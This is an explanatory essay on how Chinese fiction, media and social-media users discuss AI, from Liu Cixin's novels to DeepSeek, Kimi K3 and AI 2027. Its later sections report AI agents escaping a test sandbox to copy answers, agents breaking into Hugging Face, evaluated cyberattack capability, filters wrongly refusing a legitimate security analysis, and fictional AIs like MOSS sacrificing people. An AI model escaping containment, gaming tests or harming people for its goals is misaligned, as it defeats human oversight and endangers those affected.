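Chinese readers can follow AI fraud and job losses in the news, but nobody has lived through dangers such as machines taking power from people, so speakers can borrow from science fiction to describe them. Some of these works are foreign, such as *The Terminator*, which Zhong Yan mentioned on Qiushi's website. The best-known Chinese works are by Liu Cixin, a former power-station engineer. He wrote the Three-Body trilogy, which began as a magazine serial in 2006, and the novella that the two *Wandering Earth* films are based on.

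The trilogy is about an alien invasion and contains little about AI, but commentators apply it to AI. In early December 2026, the investment firm Jiyuan Capital published an article about two of the aliens' devices. Sophons are protons that the aliens have turned into computers, which spy on people and disrupt physics experiments. The "droplet" is a small, smooth probe that attacks humanity's space fleet. The article says that neither is AI in today's sense, but likens the sophon to a future AI connected to satellites and sensors, and the droplet to automated weapons. These comparisons give no reason to expect AI to be hostile, but the trilogy's "dark forest" argument does.

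### The dark forest argument

In *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second novel, a character called Luo Ji works out why the universe seems so quiet. His reasoning has five premises:

1. Survival is every civilisation's first need.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Civilisations light years apart cannot be sure of each other's intentions, or of what the other side believes about theirs. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion (猜疑链).
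4. A weak civilisation can overtake a strong one very quickly, through a "technological explosion" (技术爆炸).
5. Destroying a distant civilisation is cheap and does not reveal where the attacker lives.

Luo Ji concludes that the safest course is to stay hidden and destroy anyone you find, like a hunter in a dark forest. His conclusion depends on the premise that attacks take few resources and are anonymous, which people can easily leave out when they retell the argument. If attacking took a lot of resources or revealed the attacker's position, leaving strangers alone would be safer.

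Applying this to AI means putting a superintelligent machine in the aliens' place. People cannot read its intentions, it cannot be sure they won't switch it off, and it may suddenly become far more capable. Each side then has a reason to strike first. Parts of the analogy fit quite well. Testers struggle to tell what a model is trying to do, and the sudden leap in intelligence described in China's 2025 safety framework has the same effect as Liu's technological explosion.

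But people build AI systems, can test them before release and own the data centres they run in, so the two sides are not like strangers meeting in space. An AI that attacked too early would lose the people who keep its power on. The argument is also wrong to locate the danger in fear and competition for survival. Bostrom's paper-clip maker is deadly although it neither fears humanity nor competes with it for survival, and a reader who has learned to look for a hostile alien could miss that kind of danger.

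Applied to China and the United States, the dark forest becomes an argument for racing, because neither government can trust the other to slow down and either might be overtaken by a sudden advance. But governments, unlike the hunters in Liu's forest, know where their rivals are, talk to them, trade with them and can retaliate. They can also agree on ways to check each other's behaviour, though this is harder for software than for missiles. Even in the trilogy, Luo Ji wins decades of peace by threatening to reveal the position of both worlds. The hunters could not have set up even a modest arrangement like the channel for reporting AI incidents that Xi and Trump agreed on.

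Liu is uneasy about how people use the idea. In *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* (陈, 2026), an interview People's Daily printed on 10 October, he says he put dark material in the books to attract readers, who now take it for a real law of the universe. He says he feels as if he had lit a fire he cannot control.

### MOSS in the *Wandering Earth* films

Liu said in March 2026 that *The Wandering Earth* was a better example of AI in his work than the trilogy. The 2019 film gave Chinese audiences a homegrown AI character, MOSS. In the film, the sun is dying, and people use giant engines to push the Earth towards another star. MOSS runs the space station that guides them. When Jupiter's gravity seems certain to destroy the Earth, MOSS prepares to fly the station away with its store of human embryos, seeds and records.

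The essay *The Wandering Earth (2019, Director Frant Gwo)* describes MOSS as programmed to preserve the station at all costs, even if the Earth is lost. The film's world government has approved the plan. An astronaut, Liu Peiqiang, disobeys, sets fire to MOSS's controls and crashes the station to cause an explosion that pushes the Earth clear.

MOSS betrays humanity if the word means the 3.5 billion people still alive on Earth, because it abandons them. If "humanity" means the species and its culture, MOSS acts reasonably on the odds it has calculated, since saving the embryos is better than losing everything. Either way, MOSS obeys the authorities and the human hero doesn't, so this is not loss of control in the usual sense. The officials who approved the plan share the blame.

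The 2023 prequel makes MOSS much harder to defend. *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, a viewer's review on Peliplat, says the film reveals that MOSS's AI series created all the crises. The reviewer quotes the AI's explanation: "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you."

Some critics still see a kind of benevolence in this. *The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist reading, treats MOSS as a benefactor that does work people would otherwise have to organise collectively, and compares their reliance on it to faith in a god. The Conversation's *What the sci-fi blockbuster Wandering Earth II can teach us* gives more weight to the harm. MOSS wants the species to survive, but it nearly destroys the Earth to test whether people will unite, and leaves more than half of them on a frozen surface.

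The critics who stress the harm have the stronger case. Nobody in the film agreed to the test or could have stopped it, and MOSS's good aim does not change that. MOSS pursues roughly the goal its makers would have wanted, but by means they would have forbidden, which is close to what Zeng Yi meant by failed alignment.

People also quote MOSS for fun. RADII's *The Wandering Earth* describes how admirers and critics of the first film fought over its score on the review site Douban, then both gave Douban's app one-star ratings. The article sums up the quarrel with MOSS's remark about asking humans to be rational: "Never raise your hopes". So quoting MOSS is poor evidence that someone fears AI.

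### What Liu Cixin has said about AI

Liu did not express a single consistent position in his 2026 remarks. On 28 March he joined a panel at the China Science Fiction Convention in Beijing, and Science Writing Review later printed an edited transcript. When the moderator asked whether AI would make people obsolete, Liu said he expected people to hand over dull tasks first, then important decisions, and finally most of the running of society. He called this a road of no return. He said AI might offer to give the power back, but people might not want it and would no longer be able to use it.

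This is a more convincing path to losing control than the dark forest, because it requires only that people find AI convenient. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, described how it might happen in programming. He said AI agents already produce more code than he has time to read, so people will leave the checking and maintenance to AI as well and eventually forget how to write code themselves. The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan was more hopeful and thought people would solve such problems once they recognised them. But in Liu's account, people recognise the problem only after they have lost the skills they would need to solve it.

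Liu was also doubtful in March about merging people with machines. The moderator thought humans and AI would evolve together, but Liu replied that this might be something people tell themselves for comfort. He asked what difference it would make to add a little human intelligence to an AI that had already far surpassed it.

In October he sounded much warmer about AI. He told People's Daily that he felt a kind of love for it, because human bodies and minds evolved for life on open ground and cannot carry civilisation across the universe, but AI might. That future "may not belong to humans", he said, but it would still have meaning. Asked about a sudden leap beyond human intelligence, he said people still had many options, and that if they couldn't beat AI they could join it. He had doubted such a merger in March. Yet he also told the newspaper that an AI far beyond people would become an "alien",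 and that people would then have to face the question of their own survival.

The change could come from the interviewers' questions, from editing, or from Liu enjoying both ideas. A novelist doesn't have to be consistent. Quoting only one of these interviews can make him sound like a prophet of doom or an enthusiast, depending on which one is chosen.

His views on AI and writing have been more consistent. In March he said his generation might be the last authors to have the honour of people being sure that a human wrote their books, whatever the quality. In October he was not yet worried about AI replacing him, but wondered what writers would be for in ten years if AI could produce something better in five minutes than a person could in five months. He uses AI mainly as a search engine. In a newer interview with the self-media channel Shipindao (食贫道), mentioned by Jiyuan Capital, he said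 he would give AI more space if he were writing science fiction now.

Public reaction to the October interview is harder to judge. The Global Times report *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (Chen, 2026) put Liu's most striking claim in its headline, but the social media discussion it describes was about when China would produce another *Three-Body Problem*. If the report is accurate, Liu's remark about a future without humans led people to talk about China's cultural influence.

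### Other authors

Other Chinese writers imagine more ordinary problems. Chen Qiufan wrote the ten stories in *AI 2041* (2021), and Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China, added an essay on the technology behind each. The stories' subjects include deepfakes, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Hao Jingfang's *Folding Beijing*, which won a Hugo Award in 2016, is closer to the employment worries of 2026 than anything about MOSS. In the story, three classes take turns using the same city. The poorest class sorts rubbish by hand, and a leader rejects a machine that could do the job, because millions would lose their work.

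Wang Jinkang also addresses dependence on AI, as Liu did in March. His novel *行歌三叠* won first prize for novels in a science fiction competition in March 2026. In it, a super-intelligent AI called Big Mama looks after people so well that they lose their drive and sense of purpose. In a May review on Science and Technology Daily's site, Peng Chao called this a warning based on present trends such as recommendation algorithms and automated decisions. Because the AI does harm through kindness, a reader could take the warning seriously without believing that machines will ever rebel.

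### State support and its limits

The state promotes science fiction as an industry and as a way to popularise science. In 2020 the national film authority and the China Association for Science and Technology published measures to support science fiction films, in which they also told filmmakers to follow Xi Jinping Thought and promote Chinese values. Global Times reports that the industry earned 126.1 billion yuan in 2025, up 15.7 percent. Games brought in 77.9 billion of that, while reading, film and television together made up about a tenth. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people encountered a story about dangerous AI.

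A page on Science and Technology Daily's site quotes a speaker at the March convention who wanted China to compete for the power to define narratives and to export rules as well as products. The *Wandering Earth* films suit this aim. In the second film, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs piece *Wandering Earth II*, China favours moving the whole planet, while the American plan would transfer human minds into AI networks.

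In January 2023 the local newspaper 海峡都市报 used the film, in which AI nearly destroys the world, to celebrate technology. Its article *《流浪地球2》中的『硬科技』* (2023) introduced real Chinese robotics through the film's robot dog. The roboticist Chen Xiaoping said that AI's effect on humanity needed more discussion, and the article then turned to the government's plan for the robot industry to grow by more than 20 percent a year.

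The limits are clearest where fiction touches Chinese politics. The Chinese book edition of *The Three-Body Problem* moved its violent Cultural Revolution scenes from the opening to the middle because the publisher thought them too sensitive. The film of *The Wandering Earth* leaves out a rebellion in Liu's novella, in which rebels overthrow the world government and then discover that it had told them the truth about the sun. Kalantzakos (2020), in *The Wandering Earth*, notes that a state-owned company produced the film, which makes political caution a plausible reason for the omission. But Silk, in *The Wandering Earth*, says the filmmakers changed much of the plot to make the story easier to adapt, and the omission alone does not show that a censor intervened.

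AI takeover does not seem to be a forbidden subject in itself, since Big Mama won a prize and MOSS appeared in two of the country's biggest films. A story in which a Chinese AI helped people overthrow the Party would probably be forbidden.

### Does fiction shape opinion about AI?

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, makes the fullest case that films mislead people about AI. In *阐释的偏差* (2022), he argues that they lead people to see AI as a humanlike robot, an all-knowing tyrant or a friend with feelings, which causes both needless panic and needless hope. Every AI film he criticises is foreign, and he does not discuss MOSS.

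Xu offers examples and reasoning but no data about audiences. His technical claims are also outdated. He thought it would be very hard to build software that could talk as freely as the AI in the film *Her*, but ChatGPT appeared three months later. Viewers who expected machines to hold fluent conversations were less mistaken than he believed.

Researchers have measured some effects of science fiction in China, but not its effect on what people think of AI. Wu, Zhou and Zhang, in *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity*, tested whether people who engage more with the genre feel closer to humanity as a whole. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes three later studies, the last of which followed participants over time. People who engaged more with science fiction later reported more awe in daily life, which predicted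 a stronger identification with humanity. People who already identified with humanity also sought out more science fiction the following month.

Research on AI itself is less specific to China. In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2025) reviewed nine studies and concluded that negative portrayals increase fear of AI. This finding is difficult to apply to MOSS because viewers disagree about whether it is a villain. Researchers could show one group a scene with MOSS and another group something else, then ask both about AI. Without such a study, the evidence that Liu's work has changed Chinese opinion about AI consists of quotations and allusions.

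### "Science fiction" as an insult and as cover

Fang Shimin dismissed extinction warnings as science fiction, and some Chinese internet users said the same of AI 2027, an American forecast of rapid AI progress. Calling a warning science fiction does not show that it is wrong, because an invented story can still describe a real mechanism, as Zhou's example of unread code suggests.

The same label can make a dangerous idea easier to print. Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, yet People's Daily let Liu speak warmly of a future that may not belong to humans, in a feature labelled "science in science fiction". An official who said the same would seem to contradict Xi, but a novelist is only imagining, accuses nobody and asks for no change in policy. The newspaper had also printed a direct warning from Zeng in January. Zeng wanted developers to slow down, whereas readers of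 Liu's interview could find the idea thrilling without thinking that anyone had to act on it.

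## Online pride in DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Chinese internet users also had a real AI to be excited about. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company based in Hangzhou, released R1, a free model that nearly matched the best-known American ones. McCarthy reports in *China celebrates DeepSeek’s breakout AI success as tech race heats up* that the company claimed to have built R1 for less than $6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments.

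### How R1 became a national event

DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had impressed specialists a month earlier, but most people in China had not heard of the company. They noticed R1 at about the same time as Americans did. By Monday 27 January the DeepSeek app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and American and European technology shares were on their way to losing nearly $1 trillion.

Dao Insights' *What do Chinese netizens say about DeepSeek, the “ChatGPT killer” AI?* reports that the hashtag "DeepSeek" topped Weibo's trending list that weekend with 110 million views. McCarthy found more than a dozen related hashtags on the list early that week. One, about DeepSeek overturning US stocks overnight, had tens of millions of views. These are counts of views rather than people, and viewing takes no effort. A triumphant comment that the old guard "may be overturned overnight" got just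 over a thousand likes.

Feng Ji, who produced the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, gave the celebration its slogan when he wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek might be an achievement that could "change a nation's fortune". Afra's *DeepSeek and Destiny* traces the Chinese term for a nation's fortune, *guoyun* (国运), to an old belief that the fate of the state followed the heavens and the cycle of dynasties. Some users took the idea of destiny literally and asked the chatbot to tell their fortunes. Feng shui masters travelled to Guangdong to study the family home of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

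A fake reply to Feng in Liang's name spread widely on New Year's Eve, though Liang himself said nothing. In it, "Liang" modestly said DeepSeek had only added a few screws to a building that others had put up. Afra thinks people shared it because they wanted Chinese engineers to be that modest.

State media and officials joined in. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the View from China* records that China Daily called it a "historical moment" for a Chinese model to surpass ChatGPT in the United States. In February, CCTV showed Liang at Xi Jinping's meeting with leading business people. But the provincial media office in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, was more careful. On 29 January it published an essay that quickly went viral, with more than 100,000 reads, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025). The essay praised the company and said China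 could match or beat anything others did, but criticised commentators who were too triumphant as well as those who were too gloomy.

### Robots and Kimi K3

Humanoid robots drew attention too. Eight days after R1 came out, some performed a folk dance at the Spring Festival Gala, the country's most-watched television show, and others raced on a marathon course later in 2025. Xinmin Weekly looked back on both events in January 2026 under the heading "the first year of humanoid robots". It also reported that "DeepSeek" had been voted China's domestic word of the year on 19 December. Robots were still drawing crowds at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

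Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the night before Xi opened that conference, was the closest thing to a second DeepSeek moment. Kimi K3 topped a ranking of how well models build web pages, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot admitted in its announcement, which 钛媒体's *Kimi K3* quotes, that the model was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

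Other coverage was less restrained. On 20 July, Global Times' *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026) presented K3 as a triumph for open source and for a "Chinese approach". Two days later, *让马斯克紧张，Kimi K3震动华尔街*, by a contributor to the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), credited K3 with wiping about $470 billion off American AI shares in 72 hours. Share prices did fall after the release, but the timing alone doesn't show that K3 was the cause. The article's headline said K3 had made Elon Musk nervous, though another contributor to the site had described him as "impressed" four days earlier.

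Ordinary users could be more practical. *Why China's internet is obsessed with Moonshot's viral new Kimi model* (2026) quotes a user in Jiangsu who said a powerful model was no use if it used too many tokens or the subscription cost too much. Published accounts of K3's reception do not give view counts like those for R1, so it is hard to say whether the excitement was as widespread.

### What people were celebrating

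Many people were mainly relieved that American chip restrictions had not stopped China. One Weibo user, quoted in Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs*, wrote that the restrictions had "failed completely". *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (武, 2025), published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued more carefully that cheap training had broken a blockade on high-end computing power. Chinese companies had found impressive ways to do more with limited computing power, but they still wanted more of it. Liang had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, and in July 2026 Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it was running out of computing power.

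Pride in open models is a bit different, because it depends on foreigners using them. DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models' weights. Afra quotes the technology writer Kevin Xu, who says Chinese engineers are thrilled when a Silicon Valley company uses their code and will fix its bugs for free, because they know many people in the West assume China copies everything.

Users also mocked the American reaction. Hashtags included "DeepSeek makes Meta panic" and, according to ThePrint, "Americans are anxious". The most popular joke was an answer from DeepSeek's own chatbot. When someone asked why shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had plunged, it listed six factors and added that "it has nothing to do with DeepSeek". Hu Xijin, the former Global Times editor, was among those who posted the answer.

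Companies also used this mood in their marketing. On 13 February 2025 the makers of the martial arts game *Justice Mobile* announced a character that would use DeepSeek to chat with players, according to TechNode's *NetEase’s martial arts game Justice Mobile introduces DeepSeek-powered character* (2025). The character's name, Shen Qiusuo, plays on DeepSeek's Chinese name. The game already had deals with five other Chinese models, so the announcement was at least as much marketing as patriotism.

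AI danger hardly comes up in these comments, but reporters writing about pride would have picked proud comments, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. What happened when a Chinese model misbehaved is better evidence of how pride affects discussion of risk.

### Two escapes, a month apart

In August 2026 Kimi K3 got out of a test environment. The American firm Frontier Security made the finding using a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, though people often describe it as a British finding. The institute called the firm's account inaccurate and irresponsible, and said the firm had set the tool up wrongly.

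OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, and Chinese outlets had treated the break-in as grave. Yicai posted the news on 22 July with a hashtag about OpenAI's "first loss-of-control accident in an evaluation". In 央视新闻's *OpenAI承认其模型失控 专家：AI安全治理迫在眉睫* (2026), the digital economy scholar Liu Xingliang compared the model to a very clever employee who finds a way round every obstacle. He said it was getting better at doing things, not becoming conscious, and that companies must give safety and ability equal importance. Huang Wenhong, a researcher interviewed by Science and Technology Daily, said the model's motive came from the task itself. These are good explanations, and they apply equally well to a Chinese model.

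Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safety filters misclassified the request as malicious. Its engineers instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Science and Technology Daily wrote in its headline that the Chinese model "saves the day" (救场), and Xinhua used the same word in a headline on 26 July. Huang concluded that security teams need a strong model that no outside company's usage policy can restrict. He was right about defenders, but criminals can use open models too, as Yoshua Bengio has objected.

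The tone changed when Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox. In *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, written for the technology outlet QbitAI, 衡宇 (2026) described K3 as a top student who had escaped "only to find the answers". The article calls the episode a small loss of control, adds a shrug emoticon, and makes fun of Google's Gemini, which had not yet escaped. But 衡宇 reported Frontier Security's criticism in full, including the charge that K3 lacked guardrails that other advanced models usually have, and explained that the worry about AI had moved from what models say to what they do.

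Three days later the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 published the most thorough Chinese account, *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). The question in the headline is whether this was loss of control or a flaw in the test. In the original version, the newspaper also said that Chinese models were far less able to carry out cyberattacks than American ones, citing a joint British and American assessment of K3 from 23 July.

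| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws, overall score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Hardest stage of that test, 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Attack on a simulated company network, 32 steps | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

The numbers suggest that the damage K3 could have done was limited, though it still completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The assessors concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. The numbers don't measure whether K3 stays within the limits people set, which was the subject of the August finding. If a model ignores limits but is bad at hacking, a successor that also ignores them and is good at hacking would be dangerous.

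This defence is odd because it treated K3's remaining lag behind American models as good news in August, when commentators in July had been proud that K3 had nearly caught up. Eric Xu's remark in September about not yet feeling the risks relies on the same gap, and each new Chinese success makes that argument a little less reassuring.

### Was the gentler treatment unfair?

Pride partly explains the milder treatment of K3, but some of that treatment was justified. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, while K3 downloaded answers from a public website. An American outlet also made the same joke as QbitAI. *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out* (2026), originally a Gizmodo article, portrays the American models as burglars and K3 as a student who notices that the teacher has left the answers on a table.

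The Chinese reports also didn't hide much. 每日经济新闻 reported that Moonshot had refused to comment, and that the company had warned in its own technical report in July that stronger agents explore more aggressively and may try to cheat. It also quoted Wang Tiezhen, formerly of Hugging Face, who wanted independent bodies to audit models before they became better at attacking. His remedy was more specific than most that Chinese outlets had proposed after the American incident.

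So pride seems to have affected the tone and the choice of comparison more than the facts. But this is based on only two articles, neither from the main state outlets. It is unclear whether Xinhua, People's Daily or CCTV covered the K3 finding, or what people on Weibo and Zhihu thought of it. One user quoted by 衡宇 suspected that AI companies were using escapes to show off their models, but that user wrote on X, which China blocks. The fairest comparison would be with a Chinese model that broke into a real company.

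### Doubters

Many people in China found the celebrations excessive. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that officials embraced K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, while some Chinese developers and technology commentators were far less convinced. A reader who lives in China commented under Afra's essay that there was very little sign of new optimism outside technology circles. This is only one person's view, but the essay's examples do come mostly from technology and entertainment.

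ThePrint reports that users, mainly outside China, complained about DeepSeek's refusal to discuss politically sensitive subjects. Users inside China had less opportunity to complain about this in public.

The developers who questioned K3 were asking whether it was as good as people said, rather than expressing worry about AI. But a few academics connected pride with risk. In March 2025, the Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu wrote in an essay that DeepSeek had introduced the whole country to AI on an unprecedented scale. The essay's title paired technological breakthroughs with reflection on their risks.

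### From below or from above?

Online pride in DeepSeek in January 2025 was partly spontaneous and partly promoted by the state. The DeepSeek hashtag was at the top of Weibo before the Zhejiang essay appeared, and a propaganda department that had planned the celebration would have had little reason to tell people to calm down. Officials then amplified the messages they liked. Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, found that Chinese state and state-linked accounts had pushed the story that DeepSeek threatened American dominance. This shows that they promoted the celebration, but doesn't establish that they started it.

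Much of the enthusiasm was also a response to reactions abroad. V3 had not set off a craze in December, when Americans were calm. In January, people shared signs of American panic, such as falling shares, app rankings and Silicon Valley's praise. An employee of a Beijing magazine told Reuters that she felt proud of DeepSeek's popularity overseas after seeing it trend on Weibo.

By the time Moonshot released K3, people knew what to expect from a "DeepSeek moment". Moonshot had a stand at the conference that Xi opened the day after the release, commentators were already watching Nvidia's share price, and Global Times had an editorial ready by Monday morning. It is much harder to tell whether state media were leading the commentators or following them.

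## What users of Zhihu, Weibo and Bilibili say about AI danger

Posts expressing pride in DeepSeek and Kimi K3 filled the trending lists, but Chinese users also write about what AI might do to them. The largest count of such posts is in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, November 2026), which covers 595,403 Weibo posts written between January 2023 and the start of September 2024. The posts predate DeepSeek's R1, the Hugging Face break-in and the calls for a slowdown.

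### Sorting 595,403 Weibo posts

Lai and colleagues found the posts with 18 search terms for generative AI and deleted the duplicates. Two people then labelled 700 posts by hand, separating those about AI's consequences for society from product news, tutorials and advertisements. The team later enlarged the hand-labelled set to 2,200 posts. They used most of these to train a language model called RoBERTa to make the same distinction, and kept 280 for a final test.

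RoBERTa classified 84 percent of the test posts correctly. It found about 80 percent of the relevant posts, and 71 percent of the posts it marked as relevant actually were. It marked 203,657 posts in the whole collection as relevant.

A DeepSeek model then processed those 203,657 posts, excluding about a quarter. It assigned one or more of 12 topics to each of the remaining 152,485 and labelled nearly all of those posts negative, neutral or positive. On 200 posts that people had also labelled, the model's main topic matched theirs 88 percent of the time and its attitude label matched 80 percent of the time.

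The second step probably removed many of the posts that RoBERTa had wrongly marked as relevant, but it could not recover the roughly one in five relevant posts that RoBERTa had missed. If many of those were jokes or used slang, the results overstate how earnest Weibo posts are.

| Topic | Share of posts about AI's effects on society |
|---|---|
| Work, productivity and industry | 37.33% |
| Imagined futures for humans and AI | 15.11% |
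| Creative work and originality | 14.37% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 13.35% |
| Governance and regulation | 11.92% |
| Education | 11.33% |

Work was by far the most common topic, at 37 percent of posts, but most of those posts were neutral or informational. That share includes posts saying that AI has sped up office work, so it does not measure how many people fear for their jobs. Deepfakes came up less often, but 83 percent of posts about them were negative.

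"Long-term and existential risk" was a separate topic, though not among the six largest. The model classified 62.2 percent of the posts about it as negative. That figure does not measure how many Weibo users fear extinction. More than a third of the posts were neutral or positive, which is a lot for a topic about a danger. Some of these may have passed on a foreign scientist's warning without comment, and others may have made fun of it.

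Over the 20 months, the share of posts about work fell by about 8 percentage points, while the share about education rose by nearly 7 points and the share about emotional relationships with chatbots rose by 4. Attitudes hardly changed. After adjusting for changes in topics and search terms, Lai and colleagues found that the share of negative posts had risen by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error.

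### Older counts from Weibo, WeChat and Zhihu

*Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong et al., 2023) examined whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had changed people's minds about AI. It covered 145,219 Weibo posts from ChatGPT's release to early May 2023. Before GPT-4, 18.4 percent of posts about ChatGPT and AI in general were negative, 7.6 percent were positive and the rest were neutral. Afterwards the neutral share fell. In posts about education, the positive share nearly doubled to 4.4 percent, but the negative share was still 12.2 percent.

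Users worried about cheating, lazy thinking and jobs. One was relieved that AI could not yet write code. Another expected AI to take over technical jobs, but thought people could never completely hand over the fields that human survival depends on.

Tian and colleagues searched for words such as "homework", "examination" and "law", so their figures are of little use for measuring concern about extinction. They found that "safe" became more common in posts about AI after GPT-4 and took this as a sign of concern. The Chinese word was presumably anquan, which also means "secure", so the increase could equally have come from posts about data security.

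Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, searched WeChat public accounts and Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020, then read and classified the results themselves.

| | WeChat (395 articles) | Zhihu (372 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors from the general public | 6.3% | 65.3% |
| Authors from academia | 47.1% | 14% |
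| Discuss AI and labour | 4% | 16.4% |
| Stress AI's risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Stress AI's benefits | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| Worries about humanity, as a share of all concerns | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| "People should adapt", as a share of all recommendations | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Most Zhihu posts discussed AI in general terms. Among specific subjects, labour was the most discussed on Zhihu and the least discussed on WeChat, probably because the WeChat writers were professors, few of whom expected in 2020 to lose their jobs to AI. The two sites gave much more similar attention to the future of humanity. On Zhihu, worries about this often came from American films and television, especially before 2018.

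Zeng, Chan and Schäfer had found little critical debate about AI on WeChat in those years, but they collected all kinds of articles about AI. A search for "AI ethics" will find people with ethical worries, so Mao and Shi-Kupfer's figures are useful for comparing those worries but can't show how many people have them.

### How Chinese users received AI 2027

The best record of Chinese users discussing an extinction scenario concerns AI 2027, an American forecast published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. It describes a race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. AI learns to do AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, while both countries cut corners on safety for fear of losing. In one ending, AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI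 under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

Parts of the AI 2027 scenario are hard to publish in China. In it, Chinese spies steal an American model, the AI built by the fictional Chinese company DeepCent betrays its makers in secret talks with an American AI, and one ending includes protests against the Chinese government.

Nine Chinese items from the first few days, 4 to 7 April, show what happened to these passages. They come from a search of news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs, which probably missed others.

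| Item | Known audience | What it included about China |
|---|---|---|
| Xinzhiyuan article on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | – | Nothing in its timeline |
| Zhihu thread | 155,480 views, at least 36 answers | A main subject of argument |
| Bilibili walkthrough of the forecast | 105 views, 1 comment | Most of the early story, but not the protests |
| Bilibili excerpt from a podcast with two of the forecasters | 844 views, no comments | Nothing about the race |
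| Weibo post by an account linked to Peking University | – | A brief mention of the race |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | – | Most of it, using a nickname for China |
| Article on Juejin, a site for programmers | 24 views | Most of it, including Taiwan |
| Tencent News column | 1 like, 1 comment | One line, with a joke |
| Post on the blog Yumiok | – | Nothing |

Apart from the Zhihu thread, these are all retellings, and five of the eight left out all or nearly all of the China story. Most of these users probably made the cuts themselves to protect their accounts. The podcast excerpt may have a more innocent explanation, because the uploader posted only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation. That left out a section called "Race with China" but also a harmless one about whether superintelligence could transform science.

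The cuts change the argument as well as the politics. In the original, fear of the other country keeps each one from slowing down. Xinzhiyuan's timeline leaves out China, so AI gets smarter on schedule until people have a few months left to control their future. A reader could reasonably see this as fate or a film plot, because the timeline omits the human decisions that cause the disaster.

Several writers also said the report has 76 pages, when it has 71. They evidently copied from one another, so the retellings are not independent readings. The programmer on Juejin retold the story most faithfully, under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". The Tencent columnist kept the forecast that China would "fully awaken" to AI in mid-2026, and asked whether it hadn't already done so.

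People on Zhihu had clearly read the original, which readers in China could open without special software. They cited Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and other foreign figures, and argued about how soon AGI would arrive and how hard it would be to control. One contributor, Hu Yiming, accepted that AI might advance quickly but questioned the forecasters' assumptions about alignment. Another, Zhang Shengwu, thought political instability could disrupt the timetable.

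Users most often complained that the forecast was hostile to China. One claimed that 28 percent of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants and asked why its former employees hated China. A few users responded by calling for a harder line on the United States or for reunification with Taiwan, which is roughly the escalation the forecasters were warning about.

The thread's 155,480 views are respectable for a long foreign report, but in January the DeepSeek hashtag had drawn 110 million views on Weibo in a weekend, about 700 times as many. The two sites count views differently, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

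### The slowdown calls of September 2026

By the time Amodei asked companies to slow down, users had a real accident to discuss. According to Zhang, people on Zhihu, on RedNote and in the comments under Liu Shengyu's viral post overwhelmingly supported the DeepSeek researcher. They praised DeepSeek's "inclusive vision" and dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". Liu had already used similarly harsh language, comparing Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

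Zhang thinks the Chinese engineers who know the American AI community best are starting to believe that anti-Chinese ideology is its only motive. Sheehan and Zhuang found a milder scepticism in China's technology and policy circles. Both descriptions could be right, because people who comment under an angry post are usually angry too.

Users who did not read English could find famous Americans on both sides of the argument in Chinese coverage. *一年后agent可能组建僵尸网络，四巨头齐呼刹车* (字母榜, 2026), published on 13 September, reported that Amodei wanted safety measures to have time to catch up with AI's abilities, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him. Three days later the Shanghai news site The Paper reported that Donald Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had agreed. One subheading described companies with their mouths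 on the brake and their feet on the accelerator.

Much less is known about users' reactions to Qiushi's November article, beyond the disagreement over whether it meant an "explosion" or a "burst". There appears to be no published count of Bilibili videos about either event.

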